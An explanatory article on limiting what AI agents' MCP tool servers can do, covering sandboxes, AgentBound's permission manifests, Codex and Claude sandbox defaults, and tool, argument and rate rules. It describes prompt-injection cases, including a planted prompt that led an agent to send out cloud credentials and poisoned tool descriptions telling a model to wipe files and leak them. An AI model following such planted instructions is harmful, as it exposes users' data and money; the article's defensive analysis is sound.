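# Runtime restrictions and timeouts on the tool servers of AI agents

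## What a tool server can do and what can be limited

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text. To read a file, run a command or send a message, the agent depends on a tool server, a program that offers a set of callable functions (tools) and executes them on request. A runtime restriction is a limit on a running tool server. It may restrict the files and networks the server can reach, the operations it can perform, or the time, memory and money it can use. The most familiar limit on time is a timeout, after which the caller stops waiting.

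Many agents communicate with their tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and gave to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted it, and by mid-2026 more than 10,000 MCP servers were reportedly in production. Revisions of the protocol are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

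### One tool call from start to finish

The host is the application that runs the agent, such as the editor Visual Studio Code or Anthropic's Claude Desktop. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and that client handles the messages with its server.

How a client connects to a tool server depends on where the server runs. Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches a local server as a subprocess, which it can also stop, and exchanges messages with it through the subprocess's standard input and output. A remote server is already running elsewhere, and the client contacts it over HTTP. In earlier revisions of the protocol, connections began with a handshake, and over HTTP a server could assign a session number that later requests had to repeat. The Model Context Protocol's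 *Key Changes* (2026) lists both as removed. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a remote server can answer it.

The client then sends the server a `tools/list` request. The response contains each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the result to the model. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to vary with the caller's credentials, so a server can hide its deletion tool from a caller with read-only access.

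When the model picks a tool, it outputs the tool's name and arguments, such as a weather tool and "San Francisco". The host intercepts this output and routes it to the right client, which sends the server a `tools/call` request. The server may reply that it needs more input first, such as confirmation before it deletes three files, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Otherwise the server runs its code, which acts on the world through the operating system. MCP carries the request and the reply, but no MCP message has to describe what the code did in between.

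The host adds the result to the conversation, where the model reads it before choosing its next action. The server also returns execution failures as results, with an error flag, so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. When a server refuses a call because of a limit, a clear message likewise helps the model plan around that limit. Adding results to the conversation is also dangerous, because it puts text that the server fetched from a web page or a file in the same context as the user's instructions.

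### Local and remote servers

An operating system normally gives a subprocess the rights of the account that started it. A local tool server can therefore open any file its user can open, make network connections and start other programs, whatever tools it advertises. For example, a server whose only tool reports the weather can read the user's private login keys. The Model Context Protocol's security policy assumes that a malicious local server can already execute arbitrary code because someone ran it, and the development kits do not defend the client against it. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that bugs in legitimate local servers could cause irrecoverable data loss.

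A remote server runs under its operator's account, on its operator's machines. For example, the official server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, runs on Sentry's own platform. A remote server cannot directly reach the files on the user's laptop. It can use what the client sends it and do whatever the user's access token allows in an online account, which may be a great deal. However, the user does not control the server's process. The client can kill a local server that does not exit, but it can only cancel its request to a remote server or stop sending new ones. The user can also revoke the token.

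The operator of a remote server can also change it without notice. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a malicious operator can rewrite tool descriptions at any time, whereas a local server installed as a package changes only when the user installs an update. He adds that few users inspect updates, so the local server's advantage is smaller than it looks. "Local" also refers only to where the program runs, and many local servers call online services with the user's credentials.

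### Three threats

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts almost forty threats into twelve categories. The design of runtime limits depends mostly on where the fault lies.

- **A malicious server.** Someone wrote the server, or altered it, to do harm. A package may contain a hidden payload, or a remote operator may copy the data that clients send. The harmful code needs no cooperation from the model.
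- **An honest server misused through planted instructions.** The server's code does what its description promises. An attacker places instructions in a document, web page or e-mail that a tool will return, and the model follows them. The harmful call that results is well formed and comes through the ordinary channel. This is a form of prompt injection, the general name for attacks through text that a model reads.
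- **An honest server that hangs or overconsumes.** A search wanders through an enormous directory tree, or a request waits for a service that never answers. Nobody need intend this, though an attacker can provoke it. SecurityWeek reported a warning about the long-running tasks that MCP now supports as an extension: an attacker can start an expensive operation with one cheap request and disconnect at once.

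### Three kinds of limit on one file server

The *Filesystem MCP Server*, a reference implementation, takes a list of allowed directories when it starts. Suppose a user starts it with one project folder on that list, and it offers tools to read, search, write and move files. The table applies each kind of limit to this server, using numbers that are only illustrative.

| Kind of limit | Example on the file server | What it stops | What it leaves open |
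|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The project folder only, and no network | Reading login keys elsewhere on the disk; sending files straight to an attacker | Overwriting every file in the project |
| Operation | Reading and searching, with writing and moving refused | Damage to files through the server's tools | Reading a password stored in the project and passing it to the model |
| Quantity | 30 seconds per call, 500 megabytes of memory, 100 calls an hour | A search that never ends; the bulk copying of thousands of files | One quick call that overwrites the one file that mattered |

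The basic argument for combining the limits is that they leave different gaps, as the last column shows. Some tools also make one kind of limit useless. If a server offers a tool that runs any shell command, allowing that one operation permits nearly everything, and only limits on reach and quantity still have an effect.

Limiting each server separately can still leave a gap when an agent uses several together. For example, a planted instruction in a project file might tell the agent to e-mail the stored password to a stranger. The file server reads a file inside its permitted folder, and a separate mail server sends one ordinary message, so both stay within their limits. MCP clients maintain security boundaries between servers, as the Model Context Protocol's architecture document requires, but data can still cross them through the model's context, because a result from one server can become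 an argument for the next. Whoever sets the limits therefore also has to consider what the servers can do in combination.

### Where a limit can be enforced

The server's own code can enforce limits. Its author knows what the arguments mean and can write precise checks. For example, a file server can resolve a path, including any symbolic links, and refuse it if it leads outside the allowed directories. If the check is correct, it works even when the model follows planted instructions, because the model can reach the disk only through the tool.

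The same check gives no protection against a malicious server, because whoever wrote the server can leave the check out or apply it only in the advertised tools while another part of the program opens files directly. The operating system grants the process the same rights whether or not the code contains the check. A malicious server can also misdescribe its tools in their annotations, the optional labels that describe how tools behave, and MCP requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

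The client or host can withhold a tool from the model, show the user the arguments and ask for approval, or stop waiting after a set time (MCP's timeout rules don't specify how long). These controls work for both remote and local servers. But the client can monitor only the messages it exchanges with a server, so it can refuse to send a request to read the key file but can't detect a weather server reading that file on its own. A server may also keep working after the client stops waiting.

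A gateway sits between agents and servers and checks each call, so an organisation can use one to apply the same rules to many agents. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* intercepts calls, limits their rate, puts them through approval, and scans the responses. It is designed to deny calls on error, so a broken component blocks them instead of letting them through unchecked.

The 2026-07-28 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes such filtering easier. HTTP requests must now include the method and tool name in their headers so that gateways and rate limiters can act on the operation without opening the message body, according to the project's announcement of the release candidate. A server's author can also mark certain arguments, such as a database region, to be copied into headers. However, a gateway that reads only headers relies on the server to reject requests whose headers and body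 disagree, and a malicious local server can bypass the gateway by opening its own network connection.

Containers and application sandboxes use the operating system to restrict what a tool server's process can do. The process must go through the operating system to open a file or a connection, so the limits hold whatever the server's author intended, provided the sandbox itself has no vulnerability. AgentBound, a research framework for confining MCP servers, takes this approach. These limits are coarse, however. The operating system can block all traffic to a mail service, but if it allows that traffic, it can't tell a message the user wanted from one that an attacker planted.

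Only the operator of a remote server can apply this kind of sandbox to it. The closest alternative for the user is to limit the scope of the access token, which the online service enforces. The Model Context Protocol's security guide recommends starting with low-risk read permissions and adding others when the agent first attempts an operation that needs them.

### What the protocol leaves to implementers

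The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises messages but does not control the processes that exchange them. The preceding revision of its *Specification* (2025) stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and left consent, access control and data protection to the people who build hosts and servers.

Under the current rules, servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, set timeouts and keep logs. In internet standards, "must" marks an absolute requirement and "should" allows exceptions for good reason. The absolute requirements therefore fall largely on servers, and the author of a malicious server will ignore them. The measures that would contain such a server are only recommended. The security guide says that clients "should" run local servers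 in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and restrict their access to files and the network.

The one firm requirement on clients at launch applies to those that offer one-click installation of local servers. They must show the user the exact command in full and get the user's approval. This helps a careful user spot a suspicious command, but it doesn't restrict the server after the user approves it.

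The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a fair reason not to require a particular sandboxing mechanism. Sandboxing differs between operating systems, and requiring one mechanism would shut out machines that lack it. As a result, two products can both follow MCP and offer very different protection. MCP also requires rate limiting without setting a rate, and under its shutdown procedure, a client should kill a local server that has not exited within "a reasonable time". Now that MCP no longer has sessions, a remote server that used to count calls per session has to count them against something else, most obviously the caller's credential. The US National Security Agency judged in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that implementers still have gaps to close before MCP is safe to use in security-critical environments.

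### The status of roots

In MCP, roots are the directories a client tells a server to work in, typically the user's current project folder. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) described roots as defining "the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem". Readers could easily have mistaken this for access control.

The Model Context Protocol's current page on roots describes them as informational guidance and states that the protocol does not make servers stay inside them. Servers "should" respect the boundaries, but any actual check is in the server's own code. The reference file server does perform one, but roots from the client completely replace the directories that the user set on the command line, so a client could widen the user's list as well as narrow it.

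The Model Context Protocol's 2026-07-28 revision deprecated roots through the proposal *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, which cited low adoption. Roots must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the revision's release, until 28 July 2027, and removing them will need a separate proposal. New software should not adopt them. Some older code already fails because a server can no longer send the client a request for its roots. According to the documentation for the protocol's Python development kit, connections under the new revision have no channel for such requests. The server has to place the request inside its reply to a tool call instead.

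The maintainers suggest passing directories as tool arguments, as resource addresses or in the server's configuration instead. All three rely on the server's code to stay within those directories. Tool arguments are the weakest limit because the model fills them in, and a planted instruction can change what it writes. The model cannot change a directory fixed in the configuration at launch.

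## The case for confining the server's process

A sandbox enforces its limits through the operating system, so it doesn't rely on the server's code to respect a directory setting. A planted instruction may cause the model to request a forbidden file, or malicious code hidden in the server may try to open it without a request from the model. The operating system blocks both attempts because its rule depends on which process is trying to open which file, regardless of the reason.

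Supporters of sandboxing point out that models don't always resist manipulation. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that about 0.1% of the prompt injections in a benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a single attempt, and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among some ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, by blocking the upload and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. The exercise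 used a single prompt, so it can't show how often such attacks succeed in general, but it does show that the model's own judgement can fail almost every time against a particular attack.

NVIDIA's red team points out in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that the host application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor it once a subprocess takes over. Attackers exploit this by calling a restricted program through an approved one. Limits set by the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

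In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for Codex, its coding agent. The first prototype had to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. Instead, it used environment variables, the named settings that a program inherits when it starts, to send web traffic to a dead address. Dummy programs stood in for the real remote-login tools. Ordinary software lost its connection, but any program could ignore the settings and connect directly, so Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". The final version runs commands under separate Windows user accounts that firewall rules can target, and users have to grant administrator rights once, at setup.

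### The alternative of asking the user

An agent without a sandbox can ask the user for permission before each risky step. Claude Code started out this way, reading files freely but needing approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. According to Anthropic, users approved about 93% of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

With 93% of requests approved, most interruptions changed nothing, and people tend to stop reading such messages. NVIDIA warns of the same habituation. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if nearly all the requests were harmless, a user who read every one would also approve nearly all of them. Some users respond to the prompts by switching them off. Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Wiesen writes, its Windows users could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let the agent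 run anything.

Anthropic then added a sandbox to Claude Code. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which restrict a process through the operating system. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and write within its project folder, but it cannot use the network unless the user permits it. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic has open-sourced the underlying software, the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime.

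The 84% figure measures interruptions to users, not harm. The sandbox makes users safer if its limits block dangerous actions, which follows from the design, or if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, yet interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems, which gets harder as agents write longer commands.

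Both percentages come from the company's own usage data. Outsiders can inspect the published sandbox code but not that data. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised Anthropic's account because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which leaves users unsure how far to trust the sandboxes.

### How AgentBound confines a server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to MCP servers. Its design follows Android's permission model, in which an app declares the permissions it may need and the phone withholds the rest. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that declares the permissions it needs. A program named AgentBox then runs the server in a container, a set of processes with their own restricted view of the machine's files and network.

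The manifest draws on a fixed vocabulary. To build it, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of AI agents from 11 papers and matched the actions in each to Android permissions. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and merged those that overlapped. They then added functions that desktop programs need. The result has fewer than twenty capabilities in five groups:

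- **Files:** reading, writing and deleting.
- **System:** reading or setting environment variables, running commands, and inspecting or stopping processes.
- **Network:** making outgoing connections, accepting incoming ones, and using Bluetooth.
- **Peripherals:** the camera, microphone, speaker and screen capture.
- **Other:** location, notifications and the clipboard.

These capabilities are too broad to enforce as they stand. A manifest might list file reading as a capability, but it can't specify where a particular user keeps the files. So when the server starts, the agent has to turn each capability into a concrete permission: a directory with read-only or read-write access, or the exact web address the server may contact. The user consents to these permissions in a dialog. If the agent requests something the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBox aborts the launch. Developers can write permanent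 permissions into the manifest, such as the address of the one service a server uses, but folders that change from run to run need consent every time. AgentBound therefore still relies on approval prompts, but it shows a few at launch instead of one for every command.

AgentBox enforces the permissions on files, environment variables and network traffic. It mounts only the approved folders in the container, so the server can't access any other folder on the host. It also sets only the approved environment variables, since these often hold passwords to online services. To restrict network traffic, it looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts, adds a firewall rule to allow traffic to each and blocks the rest.

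Bühler and colleagues implemented fine-grained control only for these three groups. On Linux or macOS, for example, a container can have either full access to the camera or none. Control over files also has a gap, because an ordinary read-write mount allows deletion as well as writing. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers a separate mode that permits writing but not deletion.

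During launch, AgentBox downloads and installs the server's package inside the container before it closes the network. Packages from the two registries it uses, npm and PyPI, can run code during installation. A malicious package could therefore briefly access the open network, as well as anything already in the container.

### A poisoned description and two servers

Bühler and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that writes documentation for a code repository. The agent uses a file server to read the code and write the result, and a web-fetching server to look up a library's documentation. The file server's manifest declares reading and writing, and the web-fetching server's manifest declares outgoing connections. At launch, the user grants read access to the code folder, write access to the README file and access to the library's documentation website.

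An attacker has altered the description of one of the tools. It now includes instructions to overwrite each file with empty content after reading it, supposedly for security, and to report the contents to malicious.org under "monitoring guidelines". The model follows these instructions and makes both calls. Both fail, whether or not anyone recognises the description as an attack. The overwriting fails because the container has only read access to the code, and the report fails because the firewall has no rule allowing traffic to malicious.org.

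However, confinement blocks only what the permissions don't allow. The README is still writable, so the same instruction could empty it. The second attack fails because the task needs a single website. A research agent might need a web-fetching server that can reach most of the internet, and that server could then reach malicious.org too.

### How accurate the manifests are

Each server needs its own manifest, so Bühler and colleagues tested whether a language model could write them. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and could download 296. For each server, one model read the source code and drafted five manifests, and a second model merged them. Generating manifests for all 296 servers cost $99.25, including a second set in Android's vocabulary for comparison.

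According to the manifests, about 83% of popular servers required outgoing connections, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote them. Few needed to run commands or use peripherals. A default of no access would therefore stop most of these servers from working, but most need only a few capabilities.

The researchers then sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers through GitHub and asked whether they were correct and complete. Only 25 developers replied, of whom 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline figure of 80.9% accuracy is based on the 17 acceptances among the 21 developers who gave a verdict. If the four open cases all ended in rejection, the figure would fall to 68%. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that the developers who answered may differ from those who didn't.

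The objections were to excessive access, and no developer reported a missing capability. One developer said his server used only online services and did not need to read files. Another wanted access limited to the environment variables that the server used, a restriction AgentBox applies at launch.

A closer check found the opposite kind of error. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each, and compared them with the generated ones. They agreed on 787 of 816 capability decisions, or 96.4%. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the model had left out. The percentage also includes every capability that a server plainly doesn't need, such as a camera for a database tool. Counted by server, 28 of the 48 manifests matched exactly. AgentBox refuses whatever the manifest leaves out, so an omission may stop part of the server from working until someone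 corrects it. The generated manifests are good first drafts, but a developer needs to review them.

### Which attacks AgentBox stopped

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that steals the user's SSH keys, the private keys for logging in to other machines. Without a sandbox, it read a key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. With file access restricted as well, it could not read the key.

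They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers, four from a public dataset of altered MCP servers and ten from a public set of security challenges.

| Attack | Did AgentBox stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A map server switches to the attacker's address | Yes | The firewall permits only Google's map service |
| A weather server rewrites the address it contacts | Yes | The firewall has no rule for the new address |
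| A time server's description tells the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | No | The transfer uses a permitted service and only its arguments change |
| A WeChat server lets attackers insert database commands | No | The server needs the database for its normal work |
| Two challenge servers have poisoned tool descriptions | Yes, both | The attacks need system resources outside the permissions |
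| One challenge server changes its description after winning the user's trust | Yes | The new description directs the model to a system file |
| Three challenge servers use prompt injection | One of three | Only one attack needs system resources |
| Three challenge servers have flaws in their own code | Two of three | Limits on files and shell commands stop two; the third flaw involves neither |
| One challenge server combines several attacks | Partly | The parts that only manipulate the model's output succeed |

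AgentBox stopped eight of the 14 attacks completely and one in part. The five it failed to stop stay within the server's permissions or act only on the model. Some of these failures were expected, because Bühler and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that never touch system resources. They still matter to users because, in the time server example, the money goes to the attacker without any server exceeding its permissions.

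The successes depend on good manifests. For the four altered servers, the researchers used manifests that the model had generated from the honest originals, and they wrote the manifests for the challenge servers by hand. But Bühler and colleagues expect developers to distribute manifests with their servers, so an attacker who publishes a server would also write its manifest. The attacker could list their own address as a permanent permission, leaving the user's consent as the main remaining check. The manifest would still make the attack easier to notice. The malicious map server assembled its address from character codes to hide it from anyone reading the source, but a consent dialog would have to display it.

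Confinement adds little delay once a server is running. Across 1,000 runs of four common operations, such as reading a file and fetching a web page, AgentBox added an average of 0.6 milliseconds on a MacBook and 0.29 on a Linux machine. It slowed startup more, usually by a few hundred milliseconds. The map server, for example, took 237 milliseconds to start on the MacBook with confinement and 79 without it. These measurements exclude the time to download and install packages.

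### Fixed addresses and missing quantities

The firewall in AgentBox works with IP addresses, which it looks up only once, when the server starts. Large online services change their addresses as they shift load between machines. After such a change, the firewall would block a host that the user had approved, and the agent would see what looks like an outage. Restarting the server would fix the connection, because AgentBox would look up the address again. Bühler and colleagues argue that slower start-up hardly matters because servers usually start once and stay active throughout a session, but the longer a session lasts, the more likely it is that an address will go out of date.

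Firewall rules based on fixed IP addresses can also permit too much. Many websites share IP addresses because they use content delivery networks, which store copies of sites and serve them from common machines. A rule that allows one site on such a network may therefore allow others. The firewall also can't distinguish between pages on the same host, even though the user approves an exact URL.

A proxy, a program that relays network requests, can check host names each time instead. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, does this with the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime for agents that work on its customers' projects. The sandbox intercepts every request and compares the destination with a list of approved domains, so the filter still works when a domain's address changes. Bühler and colleagues considered filtering by name through Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers,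 but judged it too heavy for a sandbox on one computer. A small local proxy would avoid most of that overhead but add more code that has to work correctly.

AgentBound's vocabulary also can't express amounts. A manifest can allow a server to write to a folder but can't limit it to 500 megabytes, and it can allow a connection but can't limit the number of requests. A server that fills the disk or runs the processor at full load for an hour wouldn't break any rule. The containers could enforce some limits, since Linux can cap the memory and processor time of the processes in them, but the manifest would need terms for these limits before a developer could declare them.

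### The Codex defaults and NVIDIA's controls

AgentBound assumes that a server's needs are few and known in advance. A coding agent's needs are much less predictable, because it runs compilers, package managers and scripts it has just written. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, explains that the company wanted defaults for this case that were conservative but still allowed "meaningful work".

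Codex may write within the workspace, so it can edit code without a prompt for every change. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the default also allows writing to the system's temporary folders. Some folders in the workspace stay read-only, including `.codex`, which holds the agent's settings, and `.git`, which can contain hooks (scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically). If the agent could edit a hook, the user's next commit might run the agent's code outside the sandbox.

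Codex is allowed to read almost any file that the user can read. OpenAI found that restricting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows, because compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings stored across the machine. OpenAI accepts that this may leave files containing passwords readable.

The network is off, so commands cannot directly upload anything, including data they have read. This also blocks legitimate downloads of software packages, which need extra permission.

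Broad read access is acceptable as a default mainly because the network is off by default. This combination matches the second of AgentBound's three tests, in which the malicious server could read the SSH key but not send it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* documents a single setting that turns the network on, so a user who changes it to install one package also removes that protection.

NVIDIA's red team divides its advice into three mandatory controls and six recommended ones. The table compares the mandatory controls and three of the recommended ones with the Codex defaults.

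| NVIDIA's control | Status | Codex default |
|---|---|---|
| No network access except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | No network access |
| No writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Writing only in the workspace and temporary folders |
| No writing to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | `.codex` and similar folders in the workspace are read-only |
| No reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Reading almost anywhere |
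| A sandbox around the whole editor and everything it starts, including tool servers | Recommended | A sandbox around the commands that Codex runs and their subprocesses |
| A separate kernel for the sandbox | Recommended | The computer's own kernel |

The other three recommendations are to ask for fresh approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, to keep passwords out of the agent's environment, and to clear out old sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate there.

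Codex largely meets the mandatory controls and departs from the recommended ones where they would interfere with normal development. The two companies therefore agree that restricting writes and network access matters more than restricting reads. A write that should have been blocked can plant a program that later runs outside the sandbox, and data sent over a network connection can't be recovered. Reading alone causes less damage as long as the data can't leave the sandbox.

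NVIDIA's rule on configuration files matters particularly for tool servers because the configuration for a local MCP server contains the shell command that starts it, and these commands often run outside any sandbox. An agent that can edit the file can make the host run an attacker's command the next time it starts the server. NVIDIA therefore wants only the user to be able to change such files, by hand, with no option to approve an agent's change.

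NVIDIA also accepts that no single allowlist suits every project. It proposes that organisations first block access to critical files in a way no user can override. Agents could then read and write freely in the workspace, except for configuration files, and get specific exceptions when a task needs them, such as access to one login key. Everything else would be blocked by default and approved case by case. The sandbox GitLab uses follows a similar pattern. It allows writing in the working folder and the temporary folder, but blocks reads of the folder where SSH keys are usually stored. That one restriction protects some of the most valuable files on a developer's machine while still letting build tools read the libraries they need.

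### What a virtual machine adds to a container

A container uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* cites recent flaws that gave ordinary users full administrator rights, and argues that containers are not a sufficient security boundary. Bühler and colleagues also note that an attacker who exploits a flaw in Docker, the container software they use, could bypass AgentBox.

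A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so a program that takes control of that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Full virtual machines can be slow to start, but stripped-down versions called microVMs start in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. MicroVMs need enough memory and processor time, and the defaults in Fedora's setup are so small that the system may kill programs for lack of memory.

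Anthropic uses different forms of isolation for different products. Its claude.ai website runs code on the company's servers in containers with gVisor, which adds a protective layer between a program and the host's kernel. Claude Code uses the operating system's sandbox. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine, partly because its boundary had to hold without help from the user. Anthropic explains that a developer can usually judge whether a shell command is safe, but an office worker shouldn't have to. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms lie outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control inside the machine.

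The virtual machine also caused problems. At first, the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault. Corporate security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

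OpenAI decided against virtual machines and containers for Codex on users' own computers because many developers have customised their laptops in ways that are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and some of their tools run only on the host. Wiesen rejected Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, because Codex has to work with the user's actual files and tools. The Home edition of Windows also lacked Windows Sandbox. But for developers who run agent-written code as part of their own applications, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data. The stronger boundary is easier to adopt in a purpose-built service because there is no customised laptop to reproduce.

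A virtual machine makes escape harder, but it doesn't protect what the user has put inside. An agent in Cowork could still damage every file in the folder the user shared with it. When a tool server can write to important files, choosing which folder to share may therefore matter more than choosing between a container and a virtual machine.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

Cowork also provides the best practical argument against confining tool servers. Anthropic originally ran local MCP servers inside the virtual machine but later moved them out. It gives three reasons: the servers were harder to audit inside, updates to the virtual machine broke software they depended on, and some servers had to work with programs on the host, such as databases. Cowork now treats local servers like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. As a result, a local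 server written by a stranger may run with the user's full rights, even though code that Claude writes runs behind a strong boundary.

The first two reasons concern convenience, and better tools could weaken them. The third is harder to avoid, because a server that manages a local database needs to reach it. However, that need doesn't justify giving the server access to everything else. AgentBound would permit the connection to the database and withhold the user's login keys.

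Wiesen rejected AppContainer, the sandbox built into Windows, for Codex because it suits applications whose needs are known exactly in advance, and Codex's are not. A weather server needs only one online service and perhaps one password, so a strict sandbox would rarely get in its way. The case for confining the process is therefore stronger for most single-purpose tool servers than for the coding agents that have received most of the engineering effort. A server that offers a general shell has needs as open-ended as those of Codex, so it requires similar compromises.

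A sandbox on the user's computer can control only whether the agent may connect to a remote server, so OpenAI advises developers to set network rules based on where each tool connection runs.

Even a perfectly enforced boundary doesn't restrict how an agent uses the tools it is permitted. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) notes that isolation in containers and microVMs doesn't govern what an agent does with a tool once the tool is inside. Some systems therefore add rules on individual operations.

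## The case for restricting individual operations

Suppose a customer-service agent has one tool that checks account balances and another that issues refunds. Both tools contact the same payment service over the same connection, with the same password. A sandbox around the process can allow or block that connection, but it can't allow the balance check and block the refund. To separate them, a rule has to depend on which tool the agent is calling, what arguments it supplies and sometimes what it did earlier. AgentBound failed to stop a redirected cryptocurrency transfer for this reason.

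A similar problem arises with scripts on a single machine. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) points out that a script that reads a log file generally has the same permissions as one that deletes it. Code review doesn't help much when an agent runs a script a second after writing it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) therefore designed Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, to check each operation separately. Rex runs scripts in a small language that has no direct access to the operating system. A script can open a file, contact a network address or stop a process only through Rex's functions, which first check a policy written in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. If the policy forbids the operation, the script gets an error that the agent can read. A sandbox can also restrict some file operations, for example by making a folder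 read-only, but operating systems have no comparable setting for actions such as issuing refunds.

### Choosing which tools to offer

The crudest way to restrict operations is to remove a whole tool from the agent's list. Many servers offer far more tools than a user needs. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) report in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the official GitHub server has more than 90, including some that delete files and workflow logs and harmless ones that fetch proposed code changes. The full set takes up over 46,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so removing unneeded tools also leaves more room for the task. According to the paper, most host applications give users no easy way to select a safe subset.

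An organisation can list the tools it permits (an allowlist) or the tools it forbids (a denylist). The two can have the same effect until the server's tools change. Almost all hosts use dynamic tool discovery, picking up new tools while running, without the user's approval. Suppose a denylist names the two deletion tools above, and the operator of the remote server then adds `delete_repository`. The agent can call the new tool immediately, because the denylist doesn't name it. An allowlist written on the same day would block it, because an allowlist blocks every tool it doesn't name.

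An allowlist also blocks harmless new tools until someone approves them. Errico and colleagues want users to see when this happens. In their design, the gateway returns a "tool unavailable" response that contains no data from the underlying service, and the user sees a notice that the agent tried an unapproved tool. An administrator then reviews the tool and decides whether to allow it. A denylist requires less review when a server often adds useful tools, but its maintainer has to spot each dangerous new tool before an agent uses it.

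Neither list helps when a familiar tool changes its behaviour. In September 2025, an update to an unofficial server for Postmark, an e-mail service, made the server's `send_email` function secretly copy every message to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. The tool kept its name, so an allowlist would still have permitted it. The server added the attacker's address itself, so a gateway checking the agent's arguments would have seen an ordinary message. Errico and colleagues recommend that organisations pin each approved server to a specific version and repeat the whole security review before accepting an update.

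### Limits on arguments

An agent that has to send one e-mail needs access to the e-mail tool. Restricting who receives the message requires a rule on the tool's arguments, because a list of allowed tools only controls which tools the agent can call. Brooker (2026), an engineer at AWS, gives the example of a refund tool behind a gateway. The policy permits a call only if the caller is the account `refund-agent` and the amount is below 500. The gateway checks the amount in each call, so it blocks a refund of 5,000 even if a planted instruction has led the model to request one.

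The rule and the tool must use the same units, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns. If a company allows refunds of up to $2,500 but the tool records amounts in cents, a rule that compares the amount with 2,500 will refuse any refund above $25.

Argument rules also depend on the tool's design. The official server for Snowflake, a data-warehouse company, has a tool called `execute_sql` that runs any database query, so a rule could restrict it only by analysing what each query does. Errico and colleagues recommend narrower tools, such as `get_revenue_for_month`, which takes a month and a year and runs a query that the organisation's data team has already reviewed. These arguments are easy to check, but the organisation has to maintain its own server, and the agent can answer only questions that somebody anticipated.

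### Limits on rates and totals

Brooker's rule would still permit a hundred refunds of 499 each. To stop them, the gateway needs a record of earlier calls, but Cedar evaluates each request without regard to previous ones.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that accepts existing Cedar policies and adds conditions on the agent's past calls and their results. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes four of these conditions:

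- `formerly` checks whether something happened within a given period.
- `count_within` counts how many times it happened.
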